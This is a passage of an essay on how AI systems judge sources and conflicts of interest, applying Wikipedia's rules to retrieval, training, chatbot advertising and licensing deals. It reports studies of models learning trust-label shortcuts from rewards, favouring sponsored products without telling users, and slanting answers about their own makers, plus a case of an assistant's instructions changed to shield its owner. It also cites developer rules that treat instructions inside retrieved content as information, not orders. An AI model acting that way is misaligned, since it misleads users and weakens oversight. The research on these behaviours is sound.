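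Their method doesn't depend on who published the text, so pairs for conflicted sources would need a different design. The developer could encourage "In a test that Clearbrook paid for, university researchers measured 99%" and discourage both "The filter removes 99% of lead" and an answer that never mentions the test. Other pairs should discourage needless caution, such as attributing the size of the cartridge to the company.

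A model can still learn the wrong lesson from rewards. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and some evidence, with each source labelled as high or low trust. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence. They think the swap should change the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict.

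Confidence and requests for evidence nearly always changed as intended. But the swap also changed between 4% and 23% of the confident verdicts of two Qwen3 models, counting the models both before and after training. Su and colleagues had trained them with this reward:

R = correct format + correct verdict + 0.5 × correct use of evidence

It doesn't mention trust labels, but on the main set of claims, training raised the larger model's share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%. A likely reason is that every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the low-trust label alone was enough to get the right answer.

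A model trained on noticeboard discussions could learn a similar shortcut. Editors mostly discuss sources that somebody doubts, so the model might learn to distrust any source that people argue about. A developer would need to add undisputed sources to the training data, along with cases in which a conflicted source turned out to be right.

Su and colleagues tried to fix this by showing the model each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarding it for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings for the smaller model, but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

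The remedy would also need adjusting for conflicts of interest. If the label changes from "independent" to "paid for by Clearbrook", the answer should report the same measurement but change its wording. The developer would have to reward the model for doing both. Apparently nobody has yet trained a model on noticeboard discussions in this way.

### Training on written rules

AI companies also publish rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information rather than orders, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that instructions in web pages and other retrieved material have no authority by default.

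These rules mainly govern whose instructions the model follows. If Clearbrook's page contained a hidden line telling AI systems to recommend the filter, a model that followed the rules would ignore it. The rules help much less with an ordinary advertising claim. A rule based on Wikipedia's practice would be more specific: "If a source stands to gain from a claim, say so in the sentence, and don't state the claim as fact unless an independent source supports it."

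Even a clear rule may not have the intended effect. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two sources after being told to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was an encyclopedia or the New York Times and the other was Reddit, the Reddit text still influenced more than half of the summaries from each of four OpenAI and Google models, as judged by another language model.

Su and colleagues also tried writing their principle into the prompt. Swapping the labels then changed more verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, and for one trained model the share that changed rose from 9% to 20%. Most of the increase came from models declining to decide, partly because they followed another part of the same prompt, which advised them not to commit themselves when they had only low-trust evidence.

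Both tests put the rule in the prompt, and training a model on examples of the rule could work better. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that some simple instructions did help, such as asking the model to rate a source's reliability before changing its answer. This suggests writing rules as steps. "Find out who paid for the test" is easier for a model to follow and for a grader to check than "be sceptical of biased sources".

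### Objections to a learned preference

Ratings change, but a model's weights stay the same until it is retrained. A model trained before CNET's sale could have kept treating the site as reliable long after editors had downgraded it. Reasoning may not correct a belief learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents containing false claims, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Telling a model to think longer and look for contradictions hardly weakened these beliefs.

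The best reply is to train the model in habits such as asking who paid for a test, and have it look up outlets' ratings in a list kept outside the model. That question will be as useful in five years as it is now, and the developer can correct the list in a day. This wouldn't remove the preferences a model has already picked up from its training text, but it would avoid adding verdicts that will go out of date.

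Users also can't see a learned preference or appeal against it, and the developer may not be able to see it either. In their main experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't tell from the model's internal activity which source a statement had come from, even though the source had affected how much the model absorbed. If a user complains, there may be no stored reason to show them.

Developers can answer part of this objection by publishing their rules, training examples and test results. Outsiders can also test a finished model by changing only the name or funder of a source and seeing whether the answer changes. A publisher that the model treated worse for no good reason could use the results as evidence in an appeal. But while any Wikipedia editor can start a new discussion, the publisher would need the developer to agree to hear the appeal and then retrain the model or override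 its preference with an instruction.

If a developer filters everything Clearbrook has published out of the training data, the model will lack information about what the company advertises. It will also be worse at recognising the company's wording when a trade site repeats it. A buyer who has seen the 99% figure in an advertisement needs an answer that explains its source.

This is a good reason to label conflicted text instead of deleting it. Gao and colleagues' labelled model scored 56.7, compared with 56.0 for one trained on a more strictly selected set, which suggests that labelling needn't make a model less capable. But they had already filtered the data once, so this doesn't show that labels can replace filters altogether. Deleting text still makes sense for spam and for surplus copies of the same release.

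Finally, governments may treat source ratings as political bias. In a 2025 letter, Senator Ted Cruz already connected Wikipedia's alleged bias with the training of language models. A developer who trained on the ratings would have to defend each one, and the evidence on whether the ratings are politically fair is too weak to settle the argument.

A developer would be in a stronger position if it trained the model to check whether a source has a stake in the claim, rather than to look for particular outlets. The same rule would then apply to a left-wing campaign group and a right-wing one, and anyone could check this by swapping the two in otherwise identical questions. But it would also apply to governments, which have a stake in claims about their own record. A government that wants AI systems to repeat its statements as fact would probably object, however evenly the developer applied the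 rule.

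## What if the AI developer has the conflict?

A Wikipedia editor with a stake in an article can let somebody else decide. An AI developer can't easily do that, because it chooses which sources its system searches, writes the instructions for weighing them and sells the result. Clearbrook might buy advertising beside the developer's answers. The magazine that printed Clearbrook's sponsored article might license its archive to the developer. A user might also ask which AI assistant to pay for, when the developer sells one of them and has published claims about how good it is.

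A developer's preference can affect millions of answers, far more than the few articles an editor who works for Clearbrook could slant. Outsiders also have no edit history to search for the developer's changes, as they do with Wikipedia articles.

### Advertising beside the answers

Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and low-cost plans. In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads don't influence answers and always appear separately, with a label. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial with the message that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude,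 according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026).

OpenAI also separates ads from answers technically, using one system to read the conversation and look for matching ads and another to write the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This should make it hard for Clearbrook to buy a better answer. It doesn't rule out slower effects, such as OpenAI training the model to keep people talking about shopping because those conversations attract more ads.

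OpenAI's promise is a very self-serving claim about its own product, so under Wikipedia's rules it has the same standing as Clearbrook's 99% claim. In March, OpenAI added that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures.

Outsiders have mostly studied who sees the ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every $1,000 of extra household income. If that rate holds across the range, an account with $50,000 more income has about 36% of the odds (0.98⁵⁰). The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* covers a study by Floodlight, which found ads on 16% of 550 queries and reported that ChatGPT almost never recommended the advertised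 brand. That fits OpenAI's promise, but Floodlight is an advertising firm, and its figures don't show what ChatGPT would have recommended without the ads.

Apparently nobody has published a good test of whether ads change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has made one possible by letting free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could open pairs of free accounts, turn ads off in one of each pair, and ask both the same questions many times. This comparison would miss a preference for advertisers that affected every account, so the auditor should also check whether ChatGPT recommends brands more often after they start advertising, compared with similar brands that don't advertise.

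*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors. The researchers had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant prioritise certain airlines, which were picked at random for each trial. The assistant then had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. But in the disclosure test, Claude failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 89%, so a model that often resists favouring a sponsor may still not tell users about the sponsorship.

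These were simulated instructions, not the ones OpenAI or Google uses. Users also have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that the best short user prompt cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users who don't know about the sponsorship have no reason to use such a prompt.

Hidden persuasion works on people as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers secretly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored and, in one condition, told the chatbot to steer shoppers towards them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results for 2,012 participants choosing e-books. People picked sponsored books much more often when the chatbot promoted them than when an ordinary search ranked them higher. They were not significantly more willing to swap their book for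 a dollar, so the experiment doesn't show that they regretted the choice.

OpenAI's present ads are far more open than that, but its rules are changing quickly. Southern (2026) counts four changes between March and August (*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Ad labels can also become less noticeable over time. Google's search ads once had a coloured background and now have only the word "Ad" in small bold type (Pixel Envy, *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*).

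### Paying the publishers it cites

A developer that licenses a newspaper's articles has a business relationship with a source it may cite. The main figures on whether this affects citations come from marketing firms. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129.3 million citations and 91 deals. Pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, compared with 6.9 for those from publishers without a deal, according to WBOC's *Press Ranger and OtterlyAI Release Study*.

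One objection is that OpenAI signs deals with publishers that are widely cited anyway. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but also that seven of the ten most cited outlets in the whole study were its partners. A deal may also give ChatGPT access to articles that other systems can't read, which would favour the partner without anybody deciding to trust it more.

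A better study would follow the same publishers before and after they signed deals. Suppose a newspaper's share of news citations rises from 2% to 3% on ChatGPT after its deal with OpenAI, and from 2% to 2.5% on a rival system with no deal. The deal can plausibly explain at most the extra half a percentage point. No good study of this kind seems to exist.

Some publishers are suing AI developers. In 2024, ChatGPT credited an Orlando Sentinel article to Time magazine, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content*. The Sentinel's owner was suing OpenAI at the time. More than a third of the responses in the Review's test had incorrect citations, so this was probably an ordinary mistake, but a reader who knew about the lawsuit could reasonably wonder whether it had influenced the answer.

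### Do models favour their makers?

Finke and Casper ran the best test so far in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026). They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about them, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. Finke and Casper registered their method before running the test.

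A raw comparison would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder about everyone. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this formula:

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θ × χ + ε

Y is an answer's score and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the type of question, and ε is what remains unexplained. χ is ½ if the story is about the model's maker and −½ otherwise. θ is the model's partiality to its maker.

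Suppose Grok averages 0.60 on stories about its maker, xAI, and 0.50 on the rest, while other companies' models average 0.45 and 0.50. The others find xAI's stories 0.05 worse than average, but Grok treats them as 0.10 better, so its partiality is about 0.15. The actual results were:

| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
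| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. Grok 4.3 gave one of the most extreme answers when responding to a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and counted xAI's quick fix in the company's favour.

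The study can't show why some companies' models do this. A company might have trained its model to protect the company, or the model might have learned to do this from text that employees wrote. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at detecting tests. One of Google's models helped choose the stories for the study. The formula adjusts for how bad each story was, but if that model had picked mild stories about Google, Google's other models would have had less to downplay.

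Not every test shows a model favoring its developer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that named one company or another, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave no higher estimate when the post named OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the post named Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models told they were "Kingo", an invented system, preferred Kingo's maker, which was also invented. Some of a model's preference for its developer may therefore come from the line in its instructions that names the developer, and a developer could test this by removing the line.

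None of this measures whether an assistant recommends its maker's products. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code favor certain companies' online services and sometimes swap one for another without being asked, but favoring a famous service isn't the same as favoring the maker's own. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,536 answers to real people's product questions. In one, Google's overview chose an Oppo phone for its camera, although Google sells phones too. One answer proves nothing, but researchers could use the same method to count how often each system picks its maker's products.

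### Applying Wikipedia's rules to a company

Wikipedia first requires paid editors to disclose their connection. For a developer, this would mean a short notice in the answer whenever a connection matters, such as "OpenAI, which makes this assistant, licenses articles from this newspaper." A general warning at the bottom of every answer wouldn't work, because people would soon stop reading it. Finke and Casper found that Claude already mentioned its connection to Anthropic in a small fraction of answers, and they suggest that developers train models to do so deliberately. Developers would also need to publish a list of their partners to support these notices. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes publishers negotiating without knowing how AI companies use their work, and readers are unlikely to know more than the publishers do.

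The next rule is not to decide your own case. A paid editor asks for a change and somebody else makes it. A developer that followed this rule wouldn't rate its partners, advertisers, rivals or critics on its own. In 2025 xAI's head of engineering said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions to make it reject sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Finke and Casper recount. Musk runs xAI, so the company's source rule protected its own head. European law already applies a similar principle to the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, which may not rank their own services above similar ones from other companies.

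Wikipedia's rules also call for outside sources to support flattering claims that a company publishes about itself. A developer's website is an adequate source for the price of a subscription. But if a user asks which assistant is most accurate, the system should look for independent tests and attribute developers' own scores to them if it uses those scores at all. This rule would be easy to put in a model's instructions and for outsiders to check.

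Review by unconnected people is the hardest rule to copy, because the reviewers need access to the system. Researchers often use the API, the interface that companies sell to programmers, but it is a poor substitute for the app. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both versions of ChatGPT within a second, the two lists of cited websites overlapped by only 12% on average. For Gemini the overlap was 15%. An audit through the API could therefore miss a bias that users of the app encounter.

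The European Union may soon improve matters. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. An auditor paid by OpenAI would be in much the same position as the university that tested Clearbrook's filter, so the auditor should state in its report who paid for the audit and what method it used.

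A public log of the company's decisions about sources would help auditors know where to look. It needn't include users' conversations. An entry might record that on 12 March the company raised a magazine's rating for product tests because the magazine now publishes its methods, and that the magazine has been a licensing partner since January. Readers could then ask whether magazines without a licensing deal had received the same treatment.

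### The case for leaving it to the company

There are good reasons not to hand all this to volunteers. Wikipedia's discussions can last for months, and some paid editors reported never getting a reply to their requests. A developer that discovers a network of fake review sites needs to act the same day. Openness also helps cheats. Marketing firms already study which pages AI systems cite, and a detailed log would save them some of the work. If anyone could vote on ratings, companies like Clearbrook would have a reason to send voters.

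A company is also accountable in ways that a crowd isn't. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had made up. They also cite US Federal Trade Commission guidance that a ranking can be deceptive if it looks objective but users aren't told that payment affected the order. Nobody can bring such a complaint against a few dozen anonymous editors who rated a newspaper unfairly.

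But people can only hold a company to account for something they can detect. No single user would have noticed a partiality of 0.04, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to find it. The argument from accountability therefore supports more disclosure. The argument about speed is better, though it applies mainly to emergencies. A developer can act at once and have outsiders review the decision a week later.

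### Who should judge the sources?

Each possible judge has a stake of its own:

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness | Its own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's in-house list | Fast, and the company is legally responsible for the product | Decides its own case, usually in private | Advertisers, partners and its reputation |
| A commercial ratings firm | Can pay trained raters and serve many developers | May keep its methods secret | Fees from developers, or from the publishers it rates |
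| A public body | Can demand records and impose penalties | Could punish outlets that criticise the government | Claims about the government's own record |
| A volunteer community | Publishes its reasons and lets people object | Slow, with few participants and a risk of organised manipulation | Its members' politics and causes |

Apparently no study has had all four judge the same sources and compared their mistakes, so any preference among them is partly guesswork. A ratings firm that depends on one large customer may hesitate to give that customer's partners bad ratings, though a firm otherwise seems the natural compromise. A public body is well placed to check whether a developer follows its published rules and discloses its deals, but it shouldn't decide which newspapers are reliable, since many report on the government that funds it.

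The most sensible arrangement is probably to divide the work between the developer and an outside panel. The developer would make everyday decisions, such as removing spam, and log any change to its ratings. The panel would decide cases that involve the developer itself or its advertisers, partners or rivals, and would publish its reasons. Its members could include people from ratings firms and volunteer communities, and the developer couldn't dismiss them. The developer would still choose which cases to send, so an auditor would need to check a random sample of the ones it kept.
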